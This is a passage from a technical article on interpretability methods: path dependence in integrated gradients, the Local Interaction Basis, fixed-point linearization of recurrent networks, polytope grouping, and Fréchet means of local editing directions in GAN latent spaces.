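
Aᵢ is the attribution to coordinate i. The attributions always sum to f(x) − f(x′), but each of them depends on the path. Consider g on the way from (0, 0) to (2, 1), where it rises from 0 to 1:

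- On the straight line, x₁ is always twice x₂, so the gradient is (0, 1) throughout. Then x₁ gets 0 · 2 = 0 and x₂ gets 1 · 1 = 1.
- Via (0, 1), the first leg changes only x₂ while the gradient is (1, 0), so neither coordinate gets anything. The second leg changes only x₁. The gradient stays at (1, 0) until x₁ reaches 1 and is (0, 1) after that, so x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0.

The path matters because the two coordinates interact. If f were a function of x₁ plus a function of x₂, then ∂f/∂x₁ would depend on x₁ alone and every path would give the same split. By Green's theorem, replacing one path with another for a smooth function of two inputs moves credit between the coordinates by an amount equal, up to sign, to the integral of ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂ over the area between the paths. For g, this mixed derivative is zero except on the lines where gates switch. Because the line x₁ = x₂ runs through the triangle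 between the two paths, the gates that make the Jacobian vary also make the attribution ambiguous.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, chose the straight line and called the resulting attributions integrated gradients:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂xᵢ)(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

The starting point x′, called the baseline, represents the absence of whatever the input contains, for example a black image or a zero embedding vector. In practice, a sum over points on the line approximates the integral. According to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019), 20 to 300 points bring the error within 5 per cent.

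Sundararajan and colleagues justified the method by axioms because they couldn't find an experiment that would do so. A common test perturbs the pixels with the highest attributions and measures the drop in the score. But the score may also drop because the network has never seen such damaged images. Their main axioms are:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one coordinate and have different outputs, that coordinate gets a nonzero attribution.
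- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions.
- Completeness: the attributions sum to f(x) − f(x′).
- Dummy: a coordinate that never affects the output gets zero.
- Linearity: the attributions for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of their attributions.
- Symmetry: if swapping two coordinates never changes the output, and both have the same value in the input and the same value in the baseline, they get equal attributions.

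The gradient at a single point fails the sensitivity axiom. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the output is higher than at the baseline x = 0. Integrating the gradient from 0 to 2 gives 1, which is the full change in output, because the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second.

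Every path satisfies the first five axioms, and Sundararajan and colleagues argue that only the straight line also satisfies symmetry. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that others have found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. They give four sets of axioms that do single out integrated gradients within a class of attribution methods. They also show that attributions for ReLU networks coincide with those for approximations that use softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU, so kinks are not a serious obstacle.

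The axioms still allow different attributions for g. Swapping x₁ and x₂ never changes g, but the symmetry axiom does not apply at (2, 1) because the two values differ. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the same problem for min(x₁, x₂), which equals g when both inputs are positive. Integrated gradients from (0, 0) give all the credit to the smaller input. The Shapley–Shubik method, from the economics of cost sharing, moves the coordinates from baseline to input one at a time and averages over all orders, which gives each coordinate half the credit. It satisfies the same axioms, because they single out the straight line only among methods that use a single path. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective". *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) states that integrated gradients eliminate path-dependence, but it would be more accurate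 to say that users of the method have all agreed on the same path.

Integration may also add nothing to the local gradient. Every straight line from (0, 0) stays inside one wedge of g, so integrated gradients multiply the gradient at x by x. All the credit goes to x₂ at (1.01, 1) and to x₁ at (1, 1.01). With a zero baseline, integrated gradients reduce to the same product in every ReLU network without biases, since shrinking the input towards zero doesn't flip any gate.

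### The baseline and the inputs in between

The most common objection to integrated gradients is that the baseline is arbitrary. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one whose output is near zero, but several baselines can meet that condition and give different attributions. The function g is zero at both (0, 0) and (0, 1). For the input (2, 1), a straight line from (0, 0) gives all the credit to x₂, while a straight line from (0, 1) gives it all to x₁. A coordinate that has the same value in the input and the baseline always gets zero credit, so with a black baseline, black pixels get none, even when the picture shows a black cat.

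They reply that people also explain an event by comparing it with what would have happened without the cause. On this view, the baseline is part of the question, and two baselines give different answers because they define different questions. This is reasonable when there is an obvious baseline, but often there isn't one. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) gives the example of brain recordings, where activity at rest is rarely zero.

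Expected gradients, which *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) introduced, average over many baselines:

EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(∂f/∂xᵢ)(x′ + t(x − x′))],

where x′ is a random training example and t is uniform between 0 and 1. Each draw needs only one gradient, and the attributions sum to f(x) minus the average output over the baselines. For g at (2, 1) with standard normal baselines, x₁ gets about 0.28 and x₂ about 0.72.

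Averaging over baselines makes the result less sensitive to any one of them, but it requires a reference distribution. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) recommends averaging because a constant baseline usually biases the explanation of an image classifier. It names a Gaussian centred on x as a common choice, which compares the input with nearby points. Sampling from the training data instead compares it with typical examples. A dataset is easier to defend than a black image for finding what sets an input apart from others, but the choice of distribution still affects the result.

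Another objection is that the path from the baseline to the input passes through inputs that never occur. The midpoint between two photographs is a double exposure, and the midpoint between two word embeddings usually doesn't correspond to a word. Training does little to constrain the gradients at such points, yet the integral gives them as much weight as any others. Sundararajan and colleagues raise a similar worry about the Shapley–Shubik method, which mixes coordinates of the input with coordinates of the baseline, but their own straight-line path also has this problem.

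The total is exact for every path, so the path need not be straight. Liu and colleagues mention work by Sanyal and Ren that adapts the path to the discrete word embeddings of language models. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) extends the method to intermediate layers by integrating along the curve that the activations trace as the input moves along its path. The network produces every activation on this curve for some input, although that input may be unnatural.

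It is also unclear whether integrating explains language models better than a single Jacobian does. Liu and colleagues score each token by how strongly a small change in its embedding can move the output in a chosen direction. They zero out the 5, 10 or 20 per cent of tokens with the highest scores and measure how far the log-probability of the correct next token falls. On two datasets and six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, their scores matched or beat integrated gradients. This test only checks how a method ranks the tokens, so completeness has no bearing on it. It also relies on damaged inputs, which Sundararajan and colleagues distrusted. Still, the results provide no evidence that integrating along a path improves the ranking.

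### The Local Interaction Basis

An attribution describes one input in existing coordinates. In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) looked for better coordinates for a whole network, in which each direction in a layer affects only a few directions in the next. They assumed that a layer has no more features than dimensions. Before running their algorithm, they rewrote the network as a single chain of layers, with the residual stream passing through each, and turned the biases into weights on an extra input that always equals 1.

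1. In each layer, centre the activations over a dataset, rotate them onto their principal components and drop components with almost no variance. Except in the last layer, rescale the rest to variance 1.
2. In the last layer, use the principal components as the basis.
3. Go back one layer. At every data point, compute the Jacobian J(x) of the next layer's chosen features with respect to the rescaled activations of this layer. Average J(x)ᵀJ(x) over the data.
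4. Take the eigenvectors of this average as the new directions, drop those with eigenvalues near zero and multiply each remaining feature by the square root of its eigenvalue. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the first layer.
5. For every pair of features in neighbouring layers, compute the integrated gradient from zero activation to the actual activation at each data point. Take the root mean square over the data as the strength of the connection.

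Only step 3 averages Jacobians, using the second-moment matrix familiar from regression. Because of the rescaling in step 1, the eigenvalues measure the effect of a change of one standard deviation. A direction therefore ranks highly only if the activations vary along it and the next layer responds to it.

Only step 5 integrates gradients, and it does so to measure the connections between directions that are already fixed. Bushnaq and colleagues skip the integral for elementwise activation functions and use the gradient at the actual activation. This is exact for ReLUs, and they found it a good approximation for the smoother GELU. The path starts from a state that no real input can produce, because even the constant input is zero there.

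For a single input, the Jacobian's singular vectors are the ideal coordinates. Using them in both layers makes the Jacobian diagonal, so each direction affects exactly one direction in the next layer. But different inputs generally need different coordinates. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the eigenvectors in step 4 as a guess at the best compromise and have not proved that they give the sparsest connections.

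They compared the new basis with ordinary principal components in networks of increasing difficulty. The simplest was a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113. Such networks represent the numbers as waves of a few frequencies, so one can check whether a direction represents a single frequency. Over five training runs, the new basis had 3 apparently irrelevant directions between the attention and feedforward layers, while principal components had 14. To keep 99.9 per cent accuracy, the new basis needed fewer connections than principal components across attention in all five runs, but across the feedforward layer in only three. It had more directions with one dominant frequency in only one run, which accounted for its apparent overall advantage on this measure. In the other four runs, principal components had at least as many.

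On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they used networks with two hidden layers that classified about 47 per cent of images correctly. The new basis had sparser connections in every layer and every run, and in one network 25 connections between each pair of layers were enough to preserve the accuracy. It also isolated one direction per layer for distinguishing animals from vehicles, whereas principal components spread this distinction over several directions. The final layer's direction separated the two groups almost as well as the full network, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.932 against 0.946 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). When they set each image's value on this direction to the average for its true group, accuracy rose from 47.6 to 54.6 per cent. Some improvement is unsurprising because this intervention supplies the true group, but it confirms that the network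 uses the direction to distinguish the groups.

The method didn't work well on language models. In GPT-2 small, Bushnaq and colleagues computed Jacobians over 512,000 tokens, which took about 24 hours on an A100 GPU. A token's position in the text explained about 97 per cent of the variance of the first four directions. Most of the others had no clear meaning. One responded most strongly to the first token of surnames and brand names, but also to other text. Principal components were about as interpretable as these directions.

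With either basis, they could remove 80 to 95 per cent of the connections before the loss rose by 0.1, which they regard as a fairly large increase. The new basis was slightly sparser in some layers of GPT-2 small and consistently sparser in the attention and feedforward layers of the much smaller TinyStories-1M. They had more data per parameter for the smaller model, so the more consistent gain may not be due to its size. They judged that a similar gain in GPT-2 small would not have made it much easier to interpret.

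Their explanation is that language models have more features than dimensions, so no basis of this kind could separate the features. A version that used the Jacobian from each layer to the final one gave similar results on modular addition and TinyStories-1M, so looking only one layer ahead is probably not the main problem. They proposed extending the theory to handle more features than dimensions. The experiments can't rule out averaging over inputs as another cause, since a language model may use the same direction differently in different contexts.

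### Perturbations of finite size

In *Deep causal transcoding*, Mack and Turner (2024) suggest a related reason for the weak result, namely that singular vectors have to be perpendicular. They add a vector θ to the residual stream at one layer and measure the average change Δ(θ) about ten layers later, over token positions and prompts. Because the derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives, the Jacobian of Δ at θ = 0 is a mean Jacobian, and its singular vectors give one set of directions.

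Suppose the mean Jacobian is u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ, where u₁ and u₂ are perpendicular but v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0.6, 0.8) are not. The input singular vectors are then proportional to (2, 1) and (1, −2). The leading one lies halfway between v₁ and v₂, and neither matches v₁ or v₂. The Jacobian alone is not enough to detect the mistake, because many pairs of directions give the same matrix.

For the other set of directions, Mack and Turner use perturbations of a finite size R and fit

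Δ(Rθ) ≈ Σₗ αₗ (exp(vₗ·θ) − 1) uₗ,

where vₗ and uₗ are unit vectors and αₗ is a strength. The exponential has terms of every order, so the fit also takes account of curvature, which can distinguish between sets of directions with the same Jacobian. The procedure makes the current vₗ perpendicular, measures how well each push Rvₗ moves the later layer along its uₗ, and replaces both vectors by the normalised gradients of that measure. After about ten rounds, the directions usually settle. The last update comes after the last orthogonalisation, so the final vₗ don't have to be perpendicular.

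In Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, they fitted 512 directions in this way. Among 240 that had similar effects on the model, the average absolute cosine between two directions was 0.36, whereas it is always zero between two singular vectors. The fitted directions also have a definite sign, since the exponential gives different results for v and −v. They depend on the choice of R. If R is very small, the linear term dominates and the fit separates non-perpendicular directions no better than the Jacobian does, and if R is very large, noisy higher-order terms dominate. Unlike for the singular vectors of a matrix with distinct singular values, there is no proof that the procedure recovers the true directions, even when the formula describes the network exactly.

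The Local Interaction Basis fits this explanation, except that its directions are perpendicular in the rescaled coordinates and not necessarily in the original ones. The two methods also combine inputs differently. Mack and Turner average the signed changes over prompts. An earlier version of their method averaged the squared size of the change, as a second-moment matrix would. They expect squaring to find more varied directions that carry over less well to new prompts, but they have not compared the two averages systematically.

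## Grouping inputs that share a linear map

Averaging Jacobians over all inputs, whether signed or squared, describes every input with the same matrix. For some functions, it is better to group the inputs and compute one mean Jacobian per group. The four-wedge function g, whose mean gradient is zero, has exactly four gradients: (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Kept separate, these gradients describe g completely if we also know which wedge each input lies in.

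To measure how much a grouping helps, let M(x) be the mean Jacobian of the group that contains x, and J̄ the mean over all inputs. The grouping accounts for a share

R = 1 − E‖J(x) − M(x)‖² / E‖J(x) − J̄‖²

of the variation between Jacobians, where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. For g, the best possible R is 0 with one group, ½ with two, ¾ with three and 1 with four. But R also reaches 1 for any function if every input has a group to itself, so it is only informative on inputs that played no part in forming the groups.

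### Linearizing around fixed points

In recurrent networks, fixed points are natural reference points for such groups. A recurrent network keeps a state vector h and updates it as new inputs arrive, and a fixed point is a state that the update leaves unchanged. *Opening the Black Box* (Sussillo and Barak, 2012) proposed explaining trained recurrent networks by their Jacobians at such points. If F(h) is the rate at which the state changes, then F(h*) = 0 at a fixed point h*. The local linearization there has no constant term, so small deviations follow a purely linear system, and the eigenvectors of the Jacobian J(h*) show in which directions a deviation grows, shrinks or persists. The Jacobian is a fixed weight matrix, with each column scaled by the slope of one unit's activation function, minus the identity. These slopes are the gates, and they depend on the state.

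Running a network forward in time leads only to its stable fixed points. To find unstable ones too, Sussillo and Barak minimise ½‖F(h)‖², starting from many states the network visits during its task. They also keep slow points, where F(h) is small but not zero, because the constant term in the linear approximation then has little effect over the duration of the task.

One of Sussillo and Barak's networks had 1,000 units and three outputs, each of which had to hold the sign of the last pulse on its own input. A search from 600 starting states found 26 fixed points. Eight are stable, one for each combination of the three signs. Sixteen have one unstable direction, and two have four. When Sussillo and Barak gradually increased the strength of one pulse from 0 to 1, the state passed closer to a point with one unstable direction and finally switched to a different memory. Explaining how the memories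 change therefore requires the Jacobians at the unstable points.

Another network, with 200 units, had to produce a sine wave at one of 51 frequencies, set by a constant input. For each frequency, the network had a fixed point in the middle of the oscillation. The eigenvalues of the Jacobian there closely matched the required frequency, even though the oscillating state stays far from the fixed point. At that distance, the linear term of the Taylor expansion around the fixed point was still at least twice as large as the quadratic term on all 51 trajectories.

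In the hardest test of the idea, Sussillo and Barak replaced a network entirely with its linear maps. The network had 100 units. It had to output the average of the last two input pulses, and stored them as a position on a two-dimensional sheet of slow points. Sussillo and Barak took 2,000 slow points and, at every moment, used the linear system of the one closest to the current state. After a new pulse, this substitute had to store the pulse as the latest value and shift the previous value into second place. The mean squared error was 0.0067 for storing and 0.074 for shifting. For pulses between about −1 and 1, these are typical errors of 0.08 and 0.27, so even 2,000 maps reproduce the shift only roughly.

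### Learning where to linearize

Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, address two weaknesses of this method. It is often unclear which fixed point to use at a given state, and errors build up when the linear systems run forward for many steps. A switching linear dynamical system moves between several linear update rules. Usually, the user chooses the number of rules and fits a separate matrix for each. Smith and colleagues instead take all the matrices from the Jacobians of one recurrent network, which they train together with the switching system.

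Let F(h, u) now be the network's next state, given its present state h and input u. The linear system has its own state a, and each step works as follows:

1. A small auxiliary network E maps a to an expansion point e = E(a).
2. The Jacobians of F at e, with u set to a reference input u*, give a matrix J for changes in the state and a matrix B for changes in the input.
3. The new state is e + J(a − e) + B(u − u*).

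Training adjusts F and E together to minimise a weighted sum of four terms. The first two are the task errors of the recurrent network and the linear system. The third is the squared distance between e and F(e, u*), which pushes the expansion points towards fixed points. The fourth is the squared distance between the states of the two systems. The fixed-point term has a weight of 100, compared with 1 to 3 for the task errors.

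Since every matrix comes from F, the number of parameters doesn't grow with the number of distinct maps. On the three-bit memory task, the expansion points formed eight tight clusters, one for each memory, and the Jacobians within a cluster were nearly identical. The same pulse has different effects in different clusters because a pulse changes the stored state only if it would flip one of the state's signs.

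In another task, a context signal determined which of two noisy inputs the network had to add up. The solution has two lines of fixed points, one for each context. In each context, the state accumulates only the relevant input, along a single direction and without decay. Averaging the Jacobians over both contexts would wrongly imply that both inputs always contribute something to the total.

Smith and colleagues also used their system in a model of recordings from 202 neurons in a monkey as it reached through a maze over 2,296 trials. The linear system had the same eigenvalues and eigenvectors at every time step of every trial, so one group was enough for all 108 reaching conditions. The method can therefore detect when inputs don't need to be split into groups.

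They measured error as the distance between the linear and nonlinear states divided by the length of the nonlinear state, averaged over new trials and ten training runs. On both synthetic tasks, the error was substantially lower than for an ordinary network linearized at the nearest fixed or slow point. The comparison favored the ordinary network, because its linear approximation restarted from the true state at every step, while the new system ran freely for the whole trial.

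However, the comparison is between two different networks. Joint training penalises departures from the network's linear approximation, and on the memory task this changed the solution the network learned. The ordinary network had stable fixed points with unstable ones between them, but the jointly trained network relied on eight points that were only marginally stable. On the other two tasks, the fixed points changed little. The low error is good evidence that one can train a network to be a collection of linear maps, but weaker evidence that ordinary training produces one.

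### Regions of a feedforward network

A ReLU network already divides its input space into regions with one linear map each. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) proves that the inputs sharing a gate pattern form a convex polytope, a region with flat sides. For a network with N hidden units, 2N linear inequalities define each polytope. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) proposes groups of neighbouring polytopes as the basic units of interpretation, because a direction alone does not account for the gates.

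They label each polytope with its gate pattern, written as a binary code. In a network with two layers of weights, the Jacobians at x and z differ by the contributions of the gates that differ:

J(x) − J(z) = Σ ± (column i of W₂)(row i of W₁).

The sign is plus if gate i is open only at x and minus if it is open only at z. Black and colleagues therefore expect similar maps when the codes differ in few places, that is, when their Hamming distance is small. This assumes that no flipped gate has unusually large weights.

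A network with N ReLUs has up to 2ᴺ codes, or about 10³⁰ for 100 units. Far fewer occur in practice, but the number still grows exponentially with the number of units. In a large network, almost every input in a sample is likely to have its own code. The mean Jacobian of a group with one member is the local Jacobian, so grouping inputs by exact region doesn't combine their local maps.

Black and colleagues therefore clustered similar codes. They recorded which units were on in the feedforward layers of the language model GPT-2 small, for tokens from the Pile, a large text collection. They then applied HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups without the user setting the number of groups. A cluster in an early layer contained "http" and "https", and one in a later layer contained expressions for groups of patients in medical trials. When they clustered the activations themselves, most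 clusters also had a single meaning.

Nearby activations also point in similar directions, so coherent clusters don't establish that regions are better units than directions. To compare the two, Black and colleagues extracted 64 directions from layer 4 of GPT-2 small by non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes activations as sums of a few patterns. They then checked which code clusters contained the activations closest to each direction. Most directions had one meaning, whereas they should have passed through clusters with unrelated meanings if meaning depended mainly on the region. Black and colleagues concluded that some directions keep their meaning across all the regions of a layer, which counts against a strong version of their own proposal.

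Their results for region boundaries were also mixed. In the image classifier InceptionV1, they divided the Hamming distance between two codes by the ordinary distance between their activations. This ratio was slightly higher for images of different classes than for images of the same class. The difference was absent in an untrained network and increased in later layers. They also expected that scaling an activation up or down would change the predicted class wherever boundaries were dense. But when they scaled activations up, the class often changed where there were few boundaries. The number of flipped gates is therefore only a rough guide to how much the network's behaviour changes.

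### Approximate groups in transformers

Gate patterns are even less reliable in transformers. GPT-2's units open gradually, and a code for its feedforward units leaves out attention and normalisation, so two tokens with the same code can have quite different Jacobians. Black and colleagues leave open how to extend their approach to attention. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) finds a matrix that reproduces a model's output at one input sequence, but the matrix is exact only there because the model is not piecewise linear. Inputs can share a map only approximately, and the number of groups depends on the error allowed.

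Some parts of a transformer may come close to having a few linear maps. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) rewrites the input and output of a feedforward layer as long lists of features, of which only a few are active at a time. In a sample of 10,000 functions from one input feature to one output feature, 88 per cent were linear, 10 per cent were JumpReLUs and 2 per cent had another shape. A JumpReLU is zero up to a threshold and then jumps to a straight line, so two groups of inputs would be enough to describe each one. But each function varies one feature while the others keep their values from a particular context, so a function that is linear in one context may have a different slope in another. The method trains the features to make the layer's Jacobian sparse, which increased the share of linear functions.

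For whole blocks, Skifstad and colleagues' results for prompts about clouds suggest that sorting prompts by topic might remove some of the variation, though a lot remained within that topic in the middle layers. Ostrow and colleagues sampled Jacobians from four language models on texts including Wikipedia articles, Python code, mathematics and news. They found that the singular values of the mean Jacobian differed markedly from those of the individual Jacobians, and they point out that if the Jacobians lie on a curved surface, their mean can easily lie off it. Means of small groups would stay closer to the surface, but the groups would divide a continuum, so no particular number of groups would be correct.

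### Distance, number and membership

The grouping depends on how we compare Jacobians. Comparing the gradients of g entry by entry gives four groups. Comparing the lines they span gives only two, because (0, 1) and (0, −1) span the same line. The mean gradient of each of these two groups is again zero, so grouping by subspace also requires an aggregate that ignores signs, such as the second-moment matrix. Grouping by gate pattern gives four groups again, but only because of how we built g. Adding a fifth ReLU that computes ReLU(x₁) and multiplying its output by zero splits each of the top and bottom wedges in two without changing the function.

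Using too few groups can be as misleading as using a single mean. Two ways of dividing the regions of g into two groups tie for best. One combines right with top and left with bottom, which gives mean gradients of (½, ½) and (−½, −½). The other combines right with bottom and left with top, which gives mean gradients perpendicular to the first pair. A clustering program would pick between them arbitrarily, and none of the four mean gradients is the gradient of g at any point.

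A good set of groups is of little use unless we can tell which group a new input belongs to. Predicting the group from the activation is better than computing the Jacobian at the new input, because with that Jacobian we would hardly need the group mean. Smith and colleagues' auxiliary network in effect predicts the group this way when it selects an expansion point. For g, the signs of x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are enough to identify the group.

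Grouping gives a usable concept basis when a small number of groups achieves a high R on new inputs and the activation alone predicts the group. Each concept is then a direction plus a condition for using it. The recurrent networks with eight memories or two contexts nearly meet this standard. Sometimes choosing a different concept makes the condition unnecessary, as "mine" did in the Othello network.

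Grouping produces a long list of special cases when many conditions vary independently. Let f be the sum of ten copies of g, each with its own pair of inputs. Then f has 4¹⁰ different gradients, more than a million, and clustering whole gradients would require a group for each. If we group the inputs separately for each copy, we need only forty groups, four per copy. Language models probably resemble f more than g, since a sentence can be in French, formal and about food at the same time. Black and colleagues recognise the same limitation in their clusters, which are equivalent to features that can only be active one at a time. They suggest looking within the codes for features that can combine, instead of assigning each code to one cluster.

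## Averaging local directions in image generators

With an image generator, researchers can apply a direction found at one image to other images and look at the results. Most work on averaging such directions uses generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn a vector of random numbers into an image. Diffusion models have since largely replaced GANs.

The StyleGAN family, the best-studied GANs, work in two stages. A mapping network turns a noise vector z into a latent vector w, each with 512 numbers, and a synthesis network turns w into an image. The space of latent vectors is called W. To edit an image, one adds a direction to w and runs the synthesis network again. Ideally, one direction would add glasses to every face and another would turn every head.

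### Directions for a single image

*Do Not Escape From the Manifold* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2021) takes the editing directions for one image from the Jacobian J of the mapping network, which turns noise z into the latent code w. J does not cover the later step from w to the image. The output singular vectors of J, u₁, u₂, …, form the local basis at w and are the directions in which w moves most when z changes slightly. Calculating them requires no images or labels.

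These directions make good edits because they tend to keep w within the region that the mapping network produces. To first order, adding (t/σᵢ)vᵢ to the noise adds tuᵢ to w, so moving w along a leading uᵢ gives a latent vector that slightly different noise could have produced. Moving w in an arbitrary direction may give a latent vector that the synthesis network never received in training, and the image may become badly distorted.

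Choi and colleagues compared the local basis with two sets of fixed directions. GANSpace uses the principal components of latent vectors sampled across W, and SeFa uses the singular vectors of the first weight matrix that acts on w. In a StyleGAN2 model trained on photographs of faces, they moved 10,000 latent vectors and measured the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for more realistic images. Small steps along the fixed directions also gave a fairly low FID, but it rose sharply with large steps, while the FID for the local basis stayed much lower. Recomputing the local basis along the way, so that w follows a curve, worked even better.

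FID measures whether the edited images look realistic, but not whether each one shows the same edit. In the side-by-side examples, the GANSpace direction for glasses also raised the head, while the most similar local direction added only the glasses.

### Angles between subspaces

If every latent vector had the same local subspace, one fixed set of directions could span it everywhere. Principal angles measure how far two subspaces differ. Let the columns of U and U′ be perpendicular unit vectors that span two k-dimensional subspaces. The first principal angle θ₁ is the smallest angle between a vector in one subspace and a vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle among vectors perpendicular to the first pair, and so on up to θₖ. The singular values of UᵀU′ are cos θ₁, …, cos θₖ, so a single singular value decomposition gives all the angles. Two distinct planes through the origin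 in three-dimensional space share a line, so their first principal angle is 0 and their second is the angle at which the planes meet.

The Grassmannian is the space whose points are all the k-dimensional subspaces of a given vector space. It is curved, like the surface of a sphere, and the shortest path between two of its points has length

d = √(θ₁² + … + θₖ²),

the geodesic distance. A simpler distance is the largest singular value of the difference between the two projectors, which equals the sine of the largest principal angle. Suppose two 50-dimensional subspaces share 49 directions and are perpendicular in the last. The simpler distance is then 1, its maximum, while the geodesic distance is π/2, or about 1.6 out of a possible 11.1.

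Choi and colleagues compared 1,000 pairs of local subspaces in W. Subspaces at random latent vectors were much farther apart than subspaces at close ones, so the local subspace turns as w moves. They were still closer together than random subspaces, so the local subspaces also have something in common. The GANSpace subspace was closer to the local subspaces than they were to one another, as one would expect of a rough average.

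In the later paper *Analyzing the Latent Space of GAN through Local Dimension Estimation*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2022) used these distances to predict where fixed directions would work. Singular values fall off quickly in W, so they chose k, the number of local directions to keep, with a statistical test that estimates how many singular values are too large to be noise. At one latent vector, the test kept 44 of 512. They then adjusted the distances between local subspaces for dimension and divided the mean distance at random points by the mean at close points, a ratio they call Distortion.

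A fixed edit should work poorly in a layer with high Distortion. For each intermediate layer of a mapping network, researchers measured how much higher the FID was after moving along the first GANSpace direction than along the first local direction. This gap correlated with Distortion at 0.98 in a model trained on cats and at 0.81 and 0.70 in two trained on faces. A mapping network has only eight layers, so each correlation rests on very few points, but all three are positive, as expected. The seventh and eighth layers had the lowest Distortion. The eighth is W, which was already preferred for editing.

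Low Distortion guarantees a shared subspace, but not good directions within it. Choi and colleagues also scored each layer by DCI, which measures how well each coordinate corresponds to a single attribute. They used 40 facial attribute classifiers to provide the labels. In the main StyleGAN2 model, layers with high Distortion had low DCI, but layers with low Distortion varied widely in DCI. Their explanation is that DCI depends on the choice of basis, whereas the distance between subspaces doesn't.

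### The Fréchet mean of subspaces

The ordinary mean of a set of vectors is the point that minimises the sum of squared distances to them. A Fréchet mean is the minimiser of the same sum for any other kind of object and distance. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *Finding the Global Semantic Representation in GAN through Fréchet Mean*, apply the idea to local subspaces T₁, …, Tₙ and minimise

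d(S, T₁)² + … + d(S, Tₙ)²

over all k-dimensional subspaces S, where d is the geodesic distance. They draw 1,000 random latent vectors, set k to the average of the estimated local dimensions, take the first k directions of each local basis and find S by gradient descent on the Grassmannian. The arbitrary signs of the singular vectors have no effect on S.

A cheaper alternative is to average the projectors. If P and Pᵢ are the projectors onto S and Tᵢ, then

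‖P − Pᵢ‖² = 2k − 2 tr(PPᵢ),

where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Minimising the total is therefore the same as maximising tr(PP̄), where P̄ is the mean projector, and the solution is the span of the k leading eigenvectors of P̄. When Choi and colleagues tried this in the StyleGAN2 face model, the geodesic version had better FID and DCI in five of the six layers.

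Neither average has to resemble the subspaces it combines. The gradient of the four-wedge function g is horizontal at half of all inputs and vertical at the other half. The geodesic objective has two equally good solutions, the diagonals, although the gradient never points along either. The mean projector equals g's second-moment matrix, which is half the identity, so it weights all lines equally.

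Editing also requires individual directions within S. Choi and colleagues obtain them in three steps:

1. Start from any basis M of S, made up of perpendicular unit vectors. At each sampled latent vector, flip the sign of the i-th local direction if its dot product with the i-th column of M is negative.
2. Project each local basis onto S and replace the result with the nearest rotation matrix.
3. Compute the Fréchet mean R of these rotations. The final directions are the columns of MR.

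The signs and order of the local directions also affect this average. The first step pairs directions by rank, so it cannot correct two local directions that have swapped ranks. It also compares the local directions with an arbitrary starting basis M. If a local direction is nearly perpendicular to its partner in M, its sign is still close to arbitrary, and the outcome may depend on M.

One can apply the same steps to the subspace of an older method, which helps to separate the effect of the subspace from that of the basis. Choi and colleagues did so in the W of the StyleGAN2 face model:

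| Directions | FID (lower is better) | DCI (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet subspace and basis | 7.49 | 0.350 |
| GANSpace | 8.90 | 0.312 |
| GANSpace subspace, new basis | 8.63 | 0.336 |
| SeFa | 11.79 | 0.307 |
| SeFa subspace, new basis | 7.89 | 0.337 |

Choosing a new basis accounts for roughly two thirds of the improvement in DCI over either SeFa or GANSpace, and the new subspace accounts for the rest. For FID, the new basis accounts for most of the improvement over SeFa but little of the improvement over GANSpace, perhaps because each FID comes from moving along a single direction. Across six layers in each of three models, the Fréchet basis had a higher DCI than GANSpace in all but one layer.

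The average also did better than the local directions it came from. Choi and colleagues drew 100 latent vectors, sampled 1,000 neighbours of each and computed DCI within every neighbourhood. In W of the same model, the Fréchet basis scored 0.740 on average and the local basis 0.665. The Fréchet basis also scored higher in two other models. If the local directions at neighbouring points rotate within a nearly constant subspace for reasons unrelated to facial attributes, averaging would remove some of this rotation. The same Fréchet basis scores only 0.350 over the whole of W. Choi and colleagues point out that directions keep their meaning more easily within a small region.

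### From the latent vector to the image

Other researchers had found much less variation. *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models* (2017) reported surprisingly little curvature in variational autoencoders, an older kind of generator, but tested only one type of network on two datasets. *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications* (Wang and Ponce, 2021) examined seven kinds of GAN and concluded that the directions that change the image most are similar throughout the latent space.

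Wang and Ponce compute the Jacobian J of the full map from latent vector to image. They represent the image by features from an image-recognition network, and distances between these features approximate human judgements of similarity. At each latent vector, they compute H = JᵀJ, whose eigenvectors are the input singular vectors of J and whose eigenvalues are the squared rates at which the image changes along them. In BigGAN, 10 of the 256 dimensions accounted for 99 per cent of the sum of the eigenvalues.

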